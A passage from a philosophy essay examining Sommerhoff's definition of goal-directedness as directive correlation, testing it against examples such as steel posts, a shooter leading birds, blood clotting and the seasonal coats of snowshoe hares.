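Bedau was criticizing Nagel, so his objections may not all apply to Sommerhoff. Among the versions Bedau considers, the closest to Sommerhoff's is the one that makes an exception for balances the system brings about, since Sommerhoff also required the mechanism to produce the match. But Nagel's test was to ask what happens when someone takes the system apart, whereas Sommerhoff's phrase "initial states of the system" applies to the intact system.

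If someone held the governor's arms up by hand while the engine ran slowly, the spread of the arms would not match the engine's speed until the person let go and the mechanism brought them back into line. Similarly, a doctor could inject a patient who has just drunk a litre of water with vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. The patient's blood would then be too dilute, but the kidneys would remove too little water until the hormone wore off. No such mismatch can ever occur in an intact bowl.

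Shattering the bowl does not change this. On a flat floor the sideways force on the marble is zero wherever it lies, so displacement and force still cannot take every combination of values. The other combinations would require bowls of different steepness, and a different bowl is not another state of the same system. This seems to be the best answer to Bedau on Sommerhoff's behalf. It isn't fully conclusive, because it treats the bowl as perfectly rigid. Real glass gives slightly, and a change in pressure takes about a millionth of a second to cross it, so a very detailed description would allow brief mismatches even in the bowl. The bowl and the governor then differ partly in how long a mismatch can last.

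The rubber pendulum is excluded by the rule that a match be necessary for the outcome, not by orthogonality. Its restoring force depends on the length of the band as well as on the bob's displacement, so at any one displacement the force could have been larger or smaller. The pendulum therefore passes Sommerhoff's test of initial states. But the bob comes to rest at its lowest point whether the band is long or short. Since the outcome doesn't require any particular force for each displacement, there is no matching condition for a mechanism to satisfy.

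This answer no longer works if the goal includes a time of arrival, as a constructed example shows. A pendulum 1 metre long takes about half a second to swing down to its lowest point, and for small swings the time is the same however far out it starts. Let G be the condition that the bob is at its lowest point half a second after release, and let c be its distance from that point when released. Take the bob's speed after a quarter of a second as the response, and its remaining distance at that moment as the circumstance. If released from 4 centimetres, it is then 2.8 centimetres out and moving at 8.9 centimetres per second. If released from 8 centimetres, both figures are twice as large. To arrive on time, the bob must have a speed in centimetres per second about 3.1 times its remaining distance in centimetres, and for small swings it always does. But someone could have flicked the bob so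 that its speed did not match its distance. If it were 2.8 centimetres out and moving at 17.7 centimetres per second, for instance, it would arrive a tenth of a second early.

This ordinary pendulum satisfies the matching condition over a range of values, the match is necessary for the outcome, and speed and distance are orthogonal. But it lacks a division between system and surroundings. In the passage Stern quotes, Sommerhoff defines e on the environment and a on the action, whereas the bob's speed and position both belong to the bob. The boundary can run inside an animal, as when bone marrow responds to a shortage of red cells in the animal's blood, but it still separates one part from another, and no boundary could separate a single bob's speed from its position.

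### Two posts and a level beam

A second constructed case has two separate parts, so that answer is not available. A beam rests on two steel posts, each 2 metres tall, in an open shed. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length for each kelvin (the same size of step as a degree Celsius). If the air warms by 20 K, each post grows by

2 m × 0.000012 × 20 = 0.00048 m,

or 0.48 millimetres. The beam rises by the same amount and stays level.

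Let c be the rise in air temperature at t0, and let a and e be the growth, in millimetres, of the left and right metal posts under a beam at t1, when the metal has warmed through. G is the condition that the beam is level at t2, which requires the posts to be the same length. Both posts grow with temperature, with a = r(c) = 0.024c and e = s(c) = 0.024c, so the matching condition a − e = 0 holds for every rise in temperature.

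The posts also pass the test of orthogonality. Someone could heat the left post with a blowlamp and leave the right one cold, so any combination of lengths within reason is a possible initial state. When the heating stops, the hot post cools to the temperature of the air and the beam becomes level again. No law of nature relates one post to the other. The law of thermal expansion relates each post's length to its own temperature, and the lengths agree only because the builder used the same metal, cut it to the same length and stood both posts in the same air. If the right post had been aluminium, which expands about twice as much, it would have grown by 0.92 millimetres and tilted the beam.

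The definition therefore implies that the left post's length is directively correlated with the right post's with respect to a level beam, but neither post seems to be trying to keep the beam level.

Requiring feedback would exclude the posts. If the builder replaced one of them with a motorised jack controlled by a tilt sensor, the jack would level the beam even after the ground had sunk under one end. Plain posts cannot do this, because their lengths do not depend on whether the beam is level. But requiring feedback would also exclude the shooter, since nobody can correct a shot once it has left the gun. Sommerhoff wanted his definition to be wider than the feedback account of 1943, and this change would lose much of that extra breadth.

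Another possible requirement is that a goal-directed system draw its energy from a source separate from the disturbance. This would rule out the marble, because the push that moves it up the side of its bowl supplies all the energy for its return, and the posts, because the warm air supplies the energy that lengthens them. It would allow the steam engine with its governor, because the engine has its own boiler. But it would also rule out the fantail, a small wheel at the back of many windmills that turns the mill to face the wind. When the wind shifts, it spins the fantail, and gears then swing the main sails round until they face the wind again. The shifted wind supplies all the energy for this, yet the fantail seems as good a case of goal-directedness as the governor.

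Or perhaps the posts lack the right history. Clockmakers built the *gridiron pendulum* on much the same principle. It combines steel rods, which expand downwards, with brass rods that expand upwards by the same amount, so the pendulum stays the same length and the clock keeps time in summer and winter. People readily say that the brass is there to compensate for the steel, presumably because somebody put it there for that reason. A condition about origins, like the one that would exclude the gun wired to its target launcher, could distinguish the gridiron from two posts that happened to match. But Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, says that theories of Sommerhoff's type treat goal-directedness as a "here-and-now" property of how a system works. On such theories, even a system that arose by accident could have a goal.

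Sommerhoff could instead accept the posts as a minimal instance. Tugby writes that, on these theories, only the level of complexity and adaptability separates goal-directed mechanisms from the rest. There should then be systems at the bottom of the scale, and the posts are a good candidate, since they keep the beam level when the temperature changes but not when the floor sinks. Accepting them is probably the most consistent course, but it brings back part of Nagel's worry. Two candles that burn at the same rate would have the goal of keeping a stick across them level. If the builder had cut one post a centimetre too long, the slope of the beam would stay the same, to within three thousandths of a millimetre, when the air warmed by 20 K, so the posts would have the goal of keeping the beam crooked.

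Bedau would reject any scale. He thinks that goal-directed systems differ from the others in kind, and that what the others do has no value. Tugby's comparison with *dispositions*, properties such as fragility, raises a different doubt about the posts. A thing that would break if struck isn't always fragile. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a polystyrene dish that is not fragile but makes an annoying noise when struck, so that a bystander who hates the noise tears it apart. Similarly, the posts would match at other temperatures but might still have no goal. Tugby suspects that no list of statements about what would happen can fully define either fragility or goal-directedness, and suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that makes such statements true. This would explain why the posts only resemble a goal-directed system. But accepting Tugby's suggestion would mean giving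 up Sommerhoff's aim of defining goal-directedness in terms that did not already include it.

The posts also show that the definition treats response and environment symmetrically, since we can call the right post the response and the left post the circumstance without changing anything. We can make the same swap in the shooting example, calling the bird's speed the response and the shooter's lead the circumstance. Both still depend on an earlier variable and match in the way a hit requires, so the bird's speed is directively correlated with the shooter's lead, with respect to the bird's being shot. The formula does not determine which variable is the response, so only our choice of labels keeps us from concluding that the bird is trying to be hit.

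One could accept this and say that directive correlation belongs to the shooter and the bird together, and that some further fact determines which of them has the goal. For example, a shooter who kept missing would change the rule for how far ahead to aim, whereas the birds would not adjust their speed to help. But a gun that aims by a fixed rule would not change its rule after a miss either, so one would have to look to the engineer who chose the rule.

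## What makes an outcome the goal

Even if the goal clearly belongs to the shooter and not the bird, the definition does not determine what that goal is. Someone has to propose a focal condition G, such as a hit, and we can then use the definition to test whether lead and speed are directively correlated with respect to it. Many other outcomes would pass the same test, but no one would call most of them the shooter's goal.

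### The effects of a hit

When the shooter hits the bird, it falls, a dog fetches it, the shooter eats it for dinner, and its fleas lose their host. None of these effects would follow a miss, so a lead that matches the bird's speed is necessary for each of them. It is also sufficient for each effect if the background circumstances include whatever else that effect needs, such as a competent dog or a working stove. The shooter's lead is therefore directively correlated with the bird's speed with respect to the fleas losing their host, just as it is with respect to a hit.

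The definition excludes some effects. The gun frightens a nearby horse however far ahead of the bird the gunner aims, so frightening the horse doesn't require the aim to match the bird's flight. But the definition can't exclude effects that depend on the hit. Choosing the earliest outcome in the chain as the goal doesn't help, because a millisecond after firing, the shot is on a course that will meet the bird's. Being on that course would then be the goal, and the hit only one of its consequences. Okasha points out that singling out one effect in a causal chain as "the" function of a trait is partly a matter of convention, and thinks the same is probably true of "the" goal.

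Behaviour can narrow the choice of goal when the possible goals require different responses. Suppose the dog can't swim, and the shooter holds fire whenever a bird is over the lake. Holding fire is the wrong response if G is a hit, but the right one if G is dinner. Psychologists use similar tests on animals. In one that Okasha takes from Anthony Dickinson, a rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then makes the reward unattractive. If the rat still presses the lever, Dickinson counts the pressing as a habit rather than an action aimed at the reward.

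A gun that fires at every bird gives no such clues. Sommerhoff could accept this, because he defined directive correlation only with respect to a stated focal condition. A gun's lead can be directively correlated with respect to both a hit and dinner, just as a town can be ten miles from one city and fifty from another, with both distances being objective facts. The question "What is its goal?" therefore has many true answers, which matters mostly when something goes wrong.

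### Systematic error

Imagine a hunter who always leads by half a metre too little because of a bent sight. The rule is r(c) = 0.1c − 0.5, which gives leads of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres for birds at 10, 15 and 20 metres per second. All three shots miss, so there is no directive correlation with respect to a hit. But now let G be that the shot passes exactly half a metre behind the bird. The matching condition becomes

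f(a, e) = a − 0.1e + 0.5 = 0,

which holds at all three speeds. The lead and the speed both vary, they could have combined in other ways, and each speed needs its own lead. By Sommerhoff's definition, the hunter is perfectly successful at missing narrowly.

Someone hired to scare birds off a runway without hurting them might shoot in exactly this way on purpose. We can't distinguish that person from the hunter with the bent sight by their leads alone. Asking how each would have led a faster or slower bird doesn't help, because both would have led it by the same amount.

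The philosopher Douglas Ehring raised this objection in 1984 against Nagel, not Sommerhoff. He imagined a bird of prey that regularly wounds its victims, though its goal is to kill them. Tugby explains that what the bird does and what it would do in other cases both misleadingly suggest that its goal is to wound.

Almost any responsive system can be redescribed in this way. For any rules r and s, we can let f be zero for the pairs of response and circumstance that they produce and one for all other pairs. The matching condition then holds automatically, and we only need to find an outcome that requires exactly those pairs. For the muddled shooter, who leads slow birds by more, that outcome is a miss one metre ahead of a slow bird, a hit on a bird at 15 metres per second, and a miss one metre behind a fast one, which nobody would call a goal. Requiring G to be a natural sort of outcome would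 not clearly help, because passing half a metre behind the bird is hardly more contrived than hitting it.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, raise a similar problem for theories that take a system's goal to be whatever state it tends to move into. On these theories, no system could fail, because any state it ended up in would be its goal, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be death. Directive correlation avoids the conclusion about death. An animal eventually dies whatever its bone marrow does, so its death doesn't require the marrow to match the shortage of red cells. But the hunter's near misses do require a match, so directive correlation still counts them as successes.

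### Failed attempts and impossible goals

Occasional failure is easier for Sommerhoff's definition to handle. The philosopher Lowell Nissen complained that theories such as R. B. Braithwaite's (1953) were theories of "trial and success" that did not allow for goals that behaviour never reaches. This complaint has less force against Sommerhoff, because a homing missile that follows a decoy is in much the same position as the shooter with a dud cartridge.

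The goal of a failed attempt is harder to identify. Israel Scheffler, who was also criticising Braithwaite, described a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat would have gone after a mouse if one had appeared, but it would also have gone after a bowl of cream, so the counterfactual test seems to make cream a goal of the crouching too.

Sommerhoff's definition does better here than the simple test because it requires a common source. Let c be the place behind the wall where a mouse is scratching, a the hole where the cat crouches, and e the hole where the mouse would come out. Both a and e depend on c, and they must agree if the cat is to catch the mouse. The position of a bowl of cream doesn't depend on c, so the crouching is not directively correlated with respect to cream. It would be only if the owner always put the cream beside the noisiest hole.

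Obstacles are a harder problem. In another of Scheffler's examples, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door. One could say that its goal is to leave, on the grounds that it would leave if the door opened. Tugby's book *Teleology* (2024) develops an objection of Nissen's by supposing that it is freezing outside. If the door opened, the dog would feel the cold on its nose and stay, but it still wanted to get out when it was pawing. Andrew Woodfield suggested that a theorist like Braithwaite might reply by adding the condition that no obstacles are present. Tugby argues that nobody could list every possible obstacle, and that defining an obstacle as whatever stops the behaviour from reaching its outcome would make the condition trivial.

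This matters for Sommerhoff because his definition also relies on background circumstances, and one has to know the goal before deciding what belongs in the background. If the hunter's goal is a hit, his bent sight is an obstacle, and one should ask where the shots would go if it were straight. The same sight is useful equipment if he is trying to miss narrowly.

Some goals cannot be achieved in any circumstances. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses, which mathematicians proved impossible in 1882. If the definition requires only that a match be necessary for G, any f meets the requirement, because G never occurs and so never occurs without a match. If the match has to be sufficient for G, no response can qualify. Neither version distinguishes a geometer who is working on the problem from one who is not.

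Some hopeless attempts can still count as goal-directed under Sommerhoff's definition. Okasha mentions salmon whose native stream has dried up, and Barandiaran and Rama describe a musician who trains to perform in a concert hall that no longer exists. Both cases can fit if the background conditions are chosen broadly enough to include ones in which the stream still has water and the hall is still standing. Sommerhoff's definition doesn't require feedback from the target, so the salmon are a harder case for definitions that do, since a stream that no longer exists sends no signals.

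The most plausible response to the geometer case is to concede that directive correlation doesn't cover it. People can pursue impossible goals because they can describe them, and directive correlation doesn't explain how people describe goals. But conceding this means giving up some of the generality that attracted Nagel.

### Fitting an outcome and occurring because of it

A response can fit an outcome even if leading to that outcome is not why the response occurs. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor held in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that purposive behaviour occurs because the system and its surroundings are in a state in which the goal requires that behaviour. Larry Wright loosened this condition in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). For Wright, a system does something for the sake of a goal G if doing it tends to bring G about and the system does it because of that tendency.

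Sommerhoff's definition seems to contain only half of this. It ensures that the shooter leads by the amount needed for a hit, but not that he does so because that amount is needed. The steel posts illustrate the gap, since they would have had the same lengths with no beam on top.

One way to look for the missing dependence is to change the lead needed for a hit without changing the bird's flight. Suppose the shooter's cartridges are replaced with slower ones, so that the shot takes 0.2 seconds to arrive instead of 0.1. A bird at 20 metres per second now flies 4 metres in that time. A shooter who follows the old rule still leads by 2 metres, and the shot passes 2 metres behind the bird. The shooter's lead therefore depended on the bird's speed, but not on what would hit the bird.

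Sommerhoff could answer by enlarging the coenetic variable. If the shooter reads the label on the cartridge and aims twice as far ahead of the bird, then c includes the speeds of both the shot and the bird, and the response fits a wider set of cases. A critic could repeat the test with a crosswind, then with stronger gravity, and any shooter would eventually fail. If acting "because a hit requires it" meant being sensitive to everything that affects hitting, nobody would ever act for a purpose. It can only mean being sensitive within limits, which directive correlation already describes. This is a fairly strong defence against Taylor's condition.

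It works less well against Wright, who allows the "because" to refer to past events. A practised shooter aims 2 metres ahead of a fast bird partly because aiming there has hit birds before, and those hits helped form the habit. The tendency to hit therefore helps explain why the shooter aims there, but directive correlation leaves this history out.

### What history can settle

Wright's condition suggests that, of all the outcomes a response fits or once fitted, the focal condition is the one that helps explain why the system has its rule. Practice shaped the hunter's rule when the sight was straight and the shots hit. Near misses did nothing to preserve the rule, so the goal is a hit and the present shots are failures. Natural selection could shape the rule in animals that don't learn, and an engineer's calculations could shape it in a machine.

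This solves the problem of the bent sight, but history doesn't always single out one outcome as the goal. If eating prey helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce, so did catching it, because they had to catch it first. Okasha makes the general point that when a later effect brings an advantage, the earlier effect that produced it does too.

Using history to identify a goal can also pick the wrong outcome. By this test, the goal of Wright's plankton would be oxygen or escape from predators, not constant light. Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a weapon that pursues innocent people against its designer's intentions. If the designer's calculations determined its goal, the goal would be the intended enemy, even though the weapon would keep chasing someone else. A beginner who has never hit anything poses the opposite problem, since no past success explains the beginner's aim.

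Another option is to look for the goal inside the system. Some theorists of feedback require a goal-directed system to contain a representation of its goal, as the setting on a thermostat's dial might represent a temperature. This would help with the beginner, who can think about hitting a bird. *Teleology* doubts that a thermostat is complex enough to represent anything. A gun that computes its lead might contain numbers for the bird's speed and the lead but nothing that represents a hit. Sommerhoff would have little reason to adopt either addition if he wanted one definition for all these systems, based on how they work at the time.

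### Bedau's argument from value

Bedau thinks the missing ingredient is value. A marble's return to the bottom of a bowl normally benefits nobody. But suppose a creature gets its sense of balance from an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The object moves just as the marble did, but it is part of a system with a goal, because balance is good for the creature. Similarly, a marble in a bowl becomes part of a system with a goal when people use it to check how steady a surface is. Bedau concludes that causal facts about how a system moves do not determine whether it is goal-directed.

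For Bedau, something is good for a beneficiary only if the beneficiary has interests of its own, independent of what anyone else wants from it, and the thing promotes those interests or is part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but the water that keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath is not good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool cannot be better or worse off. Bedau treats value as necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness, and he allows for cases in which someone merely believed an outcome to be good.

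Requiring a goal to be good for the agent would settle several of the choices that directive correlation leaves open. A hit is good for the hunter and a near miss is not, so the hunter with the bent sight is failing. Being hit is bad for the bird, which is a reason to deny that the bird is trying to be hit. But the hunter's goal could still be either the hit or dinner, since the hit is good as a means to dinner.

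The argument from the balance organ is less convincing, because Bedau's example changes two things at once. The marble acquires both value and connections to the rest of the creature. If the creature leans left when the marble rolls right, its correction matches its tilt as staying upright requires. This is a directive correlation, and it would exist even if staying upright did the creature no good. Bedau anticipates an appeal to the larger system and replies that a complicated solar system could also contain a simple part that returns to equilibrium without having a goal. But such a solar system need not contain anything like the connection between tilt and correction.

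The weapon that hunts innocent people is a problem for him too. The people running from it would have every reason to say the weapon was after them, even though its pursuit might benefit nobody and nobody intended it or believed it to be good.

Another objection is that science deals in facts, and value is not a fact. Bedau answers that whether water makes a plant healthier is a question we can investigate, unlike disputed questions of right and wrong. He also points out that his theory doesn't depend on any one view of value. If people merely project value onto the world, perhaps they project goals as well.

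### Whether goals are facts

Okasha suggests that the systems theorists call goal-directed may belong together only because they all remind people of someone pursuing an aim. These systems include developing embryos, healing tissues, migrating birds, people writing articles, and engines. All of them may reach an endpoint despite disturbances, but the explanation of how a tadpole becomes a frog does not explain how a salmon finds its stream. Biologists also use the word "function" constantly and "goal-directed" much less often. Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see intention and purpose where there is none.

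The hunting spider *Portia* illustrates how misleading the resemblance can be. Experiments show that it chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision, without planning. Yet it makes long detours around obstacles, losing sight of its prey on the way, and seems to survey the route before it sets out.

This counts against the idea that the spider has a plan, but not against Sommerhoff's account. The spider's turns still match the layout of the obstacles as they must for it to reach the prey, and they would do so if the obstacles were arranged in various other ways. Directive correlation can therefore be real even when observers only imagine the forethought. Tadpoles and salmon can also both show it without working alike, much as two very different machines can both be efficient.

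Okasha's doubt is more convincing when applied to the choice of one outcome as the goal. He argues that behaviour greatly underdetermines the goal, and that theories like Sommerhoff's and Nagel's have never identified it uniquely. He thinks the best hope for treating goals as objective lies in inner representations that help produce the behaviour. If no such feature picks out the right class of processes, he would conclude that those processes have nothing deeper in common. According to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological notions are widely considered ineliminable from biology because they help to explain things. That is a reason not to ban them, but a notion can be useful in explanations without each process having exactly one correct goal.

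### Mistakes

In the philosophy of biology, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that goal-directed activity can, by its nature, go well or badly. They do not tie this to consciousness or intention, and their main example is blood clotting.

Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, detect an injury only indirectly, by responding to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that a damaged blood vessel exposes. Hill and colleagues call such a sign a *marker*. A marker can be present without the thing it usually indicates. A fatty deposit in an artery may carry the same sequence, and the resulting clot can block the artery although there was no wound to seal. Mimics take advantage of this, as when the chicks of a parasitic bird sing like their hosts' own young and get fed.

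Chemistry alone does not show which responses are mistakes. Two very different markers might both trigger clotting at the right time, while a third that differs only slightly from the first causes fatal clots. Hill and colleagues conclude that identifying mistakes requires a standard of correctness, which comes from what the organism must do to survive.

Sommerhoff's definition can describe these mistakes once someone has chosen the focal condition, G. A clot with no wound to seal is a mismatch if G is the prevention of dangerous blood loss, but a success if G is that clots form wherever the marker appears. Hill and colleagues base the first choice on the premise that organisms have survival goals, which few biologists would dispute, rather than deriving it from the behaviour of platelets. Their formal definition of a marker already refers to a goal.

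Barandiaran and Rama look for the standard in how an agent's goals depend on one another. Their example is a party guest who wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass, as a way of feeling at ease. The guest finds none in the refrigerator or the pantry, tries a shop, and finally gets it at a café. Each failure affects what the guest does next, because another goal, feeling at ease, depends on getting the drink. An agent may try again, change its method or give up in favour of something else. Their account does not count blind repetition as goal-directed, so it excludes a gun that follows the same fixed rule and keeps missing.

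Changing the rule after a miss distinguished the shooter from the birds, and it also distinguishes the hunter with the bent sight from the person on the runway. The two fire identical shots as long as they follow the same rule, but only the hunter has a reason to change it. If someone straightened both sights, the person on the runway would be the one to adjust.

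## Range, precision and time scale

The definition requires only two values in C, so a system either meets it or doesn't. But systems that meet it can differ greatly in how much they can cope with. Fred Emery's presentation of Sommerhoff's scheme allows for differences in the range of starting conditions, the range of later circumstances for which the system has a matching response, how closely the responses match the circumstances, and the times between t0, t1 and t2.

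### How far and how closely

Suppose the shooter can lead a bird by at most 2.2 metres, and a shot still hits if the lead is wrong by up to 0.3 metres. The shooter's rule is now r(c) = 0.1c for birds up to 22 metres per second and r(c) = 2.2 for anything faster. The matching condition becomes

|a − 0.1e| ≤ 0.3.

A bird flying at 25 m/s needs a lead of 2.5 metres. The shooter leads it by only 2.2 metres and just hits it, but would miss a bird flying at 26 m/s. If no bird flies slower than 10 m/s, the range is 10 to 25 m/s.

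At the top of this range, between 22 and 25 m/s, the lead stays at 2.2 metres. If C contained only those speeds, every shot would hit, but there would be no directive correlation because the response would not vary. So we can't find the range by testing one speed at a time and counting the hits.

A larger allowance for error widens the range but leaves the shooter less to do. With an allowance of 0.3 metres, even a gun fixed at a single lead hits birds across a 6 m/s band of speeds. The table compares this gun with the shooter for several allowances.

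| Error allowed | Speeds the shooter can hit | Width of that range | Width for the best fixed lead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 10–22 m/s | 12 m/s | 0 m/s | 12 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 10–23 m/s | 13 m/s | 2 m/s | 11 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 10–25 m/s | 15 m/s | 6 m/s | 9 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 10–28 m/s | 18 m/s | 12 m/s | 6 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 10–34 m/s | 24 m/s | 24 m/s | 0 m/s |

With an allowance of 1.2 metres, a gun fixed at 2.2 metres hits every bird the shooter can hit. A wide range may therefore mean only that the goal is easy, and the last column is a better guide to how much the shooter's adjustments achieve.

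Emery writes that the degree of matching shows in "the probability or precision of achieving the goal". Probability and precision can rank two shooters differently, so anyone comparing how closely they match the birds has to choose a measure first. One shooter's lead might always be wrong by 0.25 metres, while another's is exactly right nine times in ten and wrong by 2 metres the tenth time. With an allowance of 0.3 metres, the first shooter hits every bird and the second misses one in ten, even though the second's average error is smaller, at 0.2 metres. If the allowance shrinks to 0.2 metres, the first shooter misses every bird and the second still hits nine in ten.

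### More than one thing to respond to

The birds so far have all been at the same distance. If the shot travels at 400 m/s, a flight time of a tenth of a second means they were 40 metres away. For a bird at distance d, the shot takes d/400 seconds, so the right lead is cd/400 metres.

A shooter who responds only to speed treats every bird as if it were 40 metres away. With the 0.3-metre allowance, this works between 34 and 46 metres for a bird flying at 20 m/s, and between 28 and 52 metres for one flying at 10 m/s. The range is now a region in a plane, with speed on one axis and distance on the other, and we can't describe it by giving a separate interval for each.

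A shooter who responds to both speed and distance, but still can't lead by more than 2.2 metres, hits whenever the required lead is at most 2.5 metres, that is, when cd is at most 1,000. That includes birds at 25 m/s from 40 metres, 20 m/s from 50 metres and 10 m/s from 100 metres. This shooter can hit every bird that the other shooter can, and many more.

Counting coenetic variables, one for the first shooter and two for the second, is an unreliable way to measure the improvement because the count depends on how we describe the situation. The right lead depends only on the product of speed and distance, and we could call that product a single variable. We can instead compare the sets of situations in which the shooters succeed, which do not depend on such choices. One system copes with more than another if it succeeds in every situation where the other does and in some where the other fails.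 If each succeeds in some situations where the other fails, we have to decide which situations matter most in order to rank them.

This affects the proposal to treat the two steel posts as a minimal instance of goal-directedness. The posts keep their beam level over hundreds of degrees with hardly any error, so neither their temperature range nor their precision makes them minimal. They rank below the motorised jack, which also copes with sinking ground, but they cannot be ranked against the shooter because the two have no circumstances or goals in common. Directive correlation thus gives a clear sense in which some systems are more adaptable than others, but it does not place all systems, from posts to people, on a single scale.

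### Learning as a slower correlation

According to Emery, Sommerhoff distinguished short-, medium- and long-term directive correlations, which correspond to behaviour, learning and the evolution of species. A single shot is a short-term case. As a medium-term example, suppose the shooter buys slower cartridges at the start of a season, so that the shot takes 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1 to reach a bird 40 metres away. The birds all fly at 10 m/s, so the right lead is now 2 metres. The shooter's first shot, with a lead of 1 metre, passes 1 metre behind the bird.

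If the shooter then corrects half of the error after each miss, the next leads are 1.5 and 1.75 metres. The third shot is 0.25 metres out and hits. The shooter now multiplies a bird's speed by 0.175 instead of 0.1. If the new cartridges had taken 0.15 seconds, the same correction rule would have stopped at 0.125, also close enough to hit.

Here the coenetic variable is the flight time of the cartridges the shooter bought. The environmental variable is the flight time of the cartridges fired later that season, the response is the multiplier the shooter has reached by then, and the focal condition is that the shooter keeps hitting birds. The multiplier is a rule that produces the lead for each bird, which is how a medium-term correlation can bring about short-term ones.

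Emery also describes chains of correlations in which the goal of one is the starting condition of the next. When a shot bird falls, where it lands determines both where it lies and where the dog runs. The hit thus creates the starting condition for the retrieve, but the dog's rule for finding birds doesn't come from the hit.

Learning gives Sommerhoff a better answer to the problem of the hunter with the bent sight. If the hunter aims farther ahead after each miss, the correction will eventually match the bend in the sight, and it would have matched a larger or smaller bend too. So there is a directive correlation with respect to hits over weeks of practice, and the definition can distinguish this hunter from the person on the runway without appealing to value or history. Learning doesn't help with a gun that cannot learn, or with deciding whether the goal is a hit or dinner, because practice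 that brings hits also brings dinners.

### Whether evolution fits the definition

The snowshoe hare of North America is brown in summer and white in winter. The shortening days of autumn, not the snow, trigger the change to white. The time of year influences both day length and the arrival of snow, so the hare's coat usually matches the ground. When the snow comes late, a white hare on brown earth is easy for a lynx to see.

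The date on which hares turn white is partly inherited, so selection can change it. Suppose the climate shifts and lasting snow arrives twenty days later than before. Hares that turn white later than their neighbours survive more often and leave more young. If selection closes a quarter of the gap in each generation, the average hare turns white fifteen days too early after one generation, about eleven after two, and less than five after five. If hares can tolerate an error of five days, the population has adapted by then.

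In the long-term case, the coenetic variable is the new snow date. The environmental variable is the snow date five generations later, and the response is the date when the average hare turns white that year. The focal condition is that the hares remain hard to see. The response and the environmental variable both depend on the new snow date, and they match within five days for any delay of up to about twenty-one days. They are also orthogonal, since someone could carry the hares to a valley where the snow comes a month later. The case therefore meets the definition, though its implications are less straightforward.

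The system that responds is the population, since no individual hare changes its inherited date for turning white. We also can't say that a particular hare would have turned white later if snow had come later in its ancestors' time, because different ancestors would have survived and that hare might never have been born. The counterfactuals are therefore about what the average hare would have been like.

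The focal condition is harder to settle. The survival of the population doesn't fit every case, because selection doesn't always promote it. In a forest, a tree that is taller than its neighbours gets more light and leaves more seeds, so tallness spreads. Once all the trees are tall, the forest gets no more light than a low one would. The trees' heights match one another, but the forest's survival never required them to be tall. A focal condition that would fit both trees and hares is that no inherited variant leaves more offspring than the common type. But any population meets this condition once selection has finished changing it, so the condition resembles the resting state of a marble in a bowl. Orthogonality still distinguishes the hares from the marble, but it didn't exclude the steel posts.

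When Sommerhoff calls evolution directively correlated, he therefore means only that species' traits come to fit conditions that last long enough, not that species progress towards complexity or intelligence.

The slower the response, the longer conditions have to last. If the snow came three days later in every generation and selection closed a quarter of the gap each time, the hares would never catch up and would end up between nine and twelve days early. To keep them within five days, the snow date could move by at most a day and a quarter per generation. Similarly, the shooter can learn to use new cartridges, but not if they change between shots. Slow correlations can supply new rules when the old ones fail, but only a fast one can respond to an individual bird.

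### Choosing one's circumstances

The shooter cannot hit a bird flying at 30 m/s. Someone who shoots at clay discs from a launching machine can avoid this problem by setting the machine to 20 m/s. Emery distinguished adaptation from cases like this, in which the system's own act is the starting condition. A system that can influence the coenetic variable may not need a wider range, since it can keep its circumstances within the range it has.

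In Emery's example of lighting a fire, the amount of wood determines both how hot the fire will be and how high the cook hangs the pot. Emery concluded that a system that can perceive and learn can determine its future more fully than one that only adapts.

The distinction between adaptive and active behaviour, however, depends on where we place t0. Emery notes that making a fire can be an adaptive response to the sun going down. The starting condition lies in the environment if t0 is sunset, but it is the man's own act if t0 is the moment he stacks the wood. Both descriptions can be true, so "adaptive" and "active" describe stretches of behaviour, not kinds of system.

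Emery wanted the distinction to help plan the social sciences for the next thirty years. A passive plan would forecast the number of schoolchildren in the 1990s and train enough educational psychologists to serve them. An active one might develop a new theory of teaching that changed what schools needed from psychologists. He hoped the social sciences would extend directive correlation by helping people to take more conditions into account, respond to them more effectively, and recognise goals they could achieve. In the shooting example, the first would be like learning to allow for distance, and the second like being able to lead by more than 2.2 metres. The third adds a new focal condition, which changes what counts as success.

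He saw that people are a difficult environment because they can adjust their behaviour to whoever studies or plans for them. A bird that learned to recognise the shooter's habits could slow down just before the shot. The circumstance would then depend partly on the shooter's rule, and improving that rule could change how the birds fly. The formula f(r(c), s(c)) = 0 still applies to any given pair of rules, but the shooter can no longer find the best rule r by treating the birds' rule s as fixed.

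### Organizations in changing surroundings

Emery had already been working on organizations' environments with Eric Trist. Their paper *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments* (1965) argued that theories of open systems, which exchange material and energy with their surroundings, had neglected how parts of those surroundings affect one another. They distinguished links within an organization, links between it and its environment in each direction, and links within the environment, which they called its "causal texture". In Sommerhoff's terms, the causal texture makes up the rule s, by which an earlier event leads to a later circumstance.

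Emery and Trist described four types of environment, which directive correlation can help to explain:

- In a *placid, randomized* environment, good and bad things are scattered at random. Nothing predicts them, so an organization can only do its best on the spot.
- In a *placid, clustered* environment, some things are signs of others, and it pays to know which.
- In a *disturbed-reactive* environment, several similar organizations want the same position, and each knows that the others know it. They are like the birds that anticipate the shooter.
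- In a *turbulent field*, the actions of large organizations set off processes in the environment itself, as soldiers marching in step can set a bridge swinging. The rule s is then changing while the organization tries to learn it.

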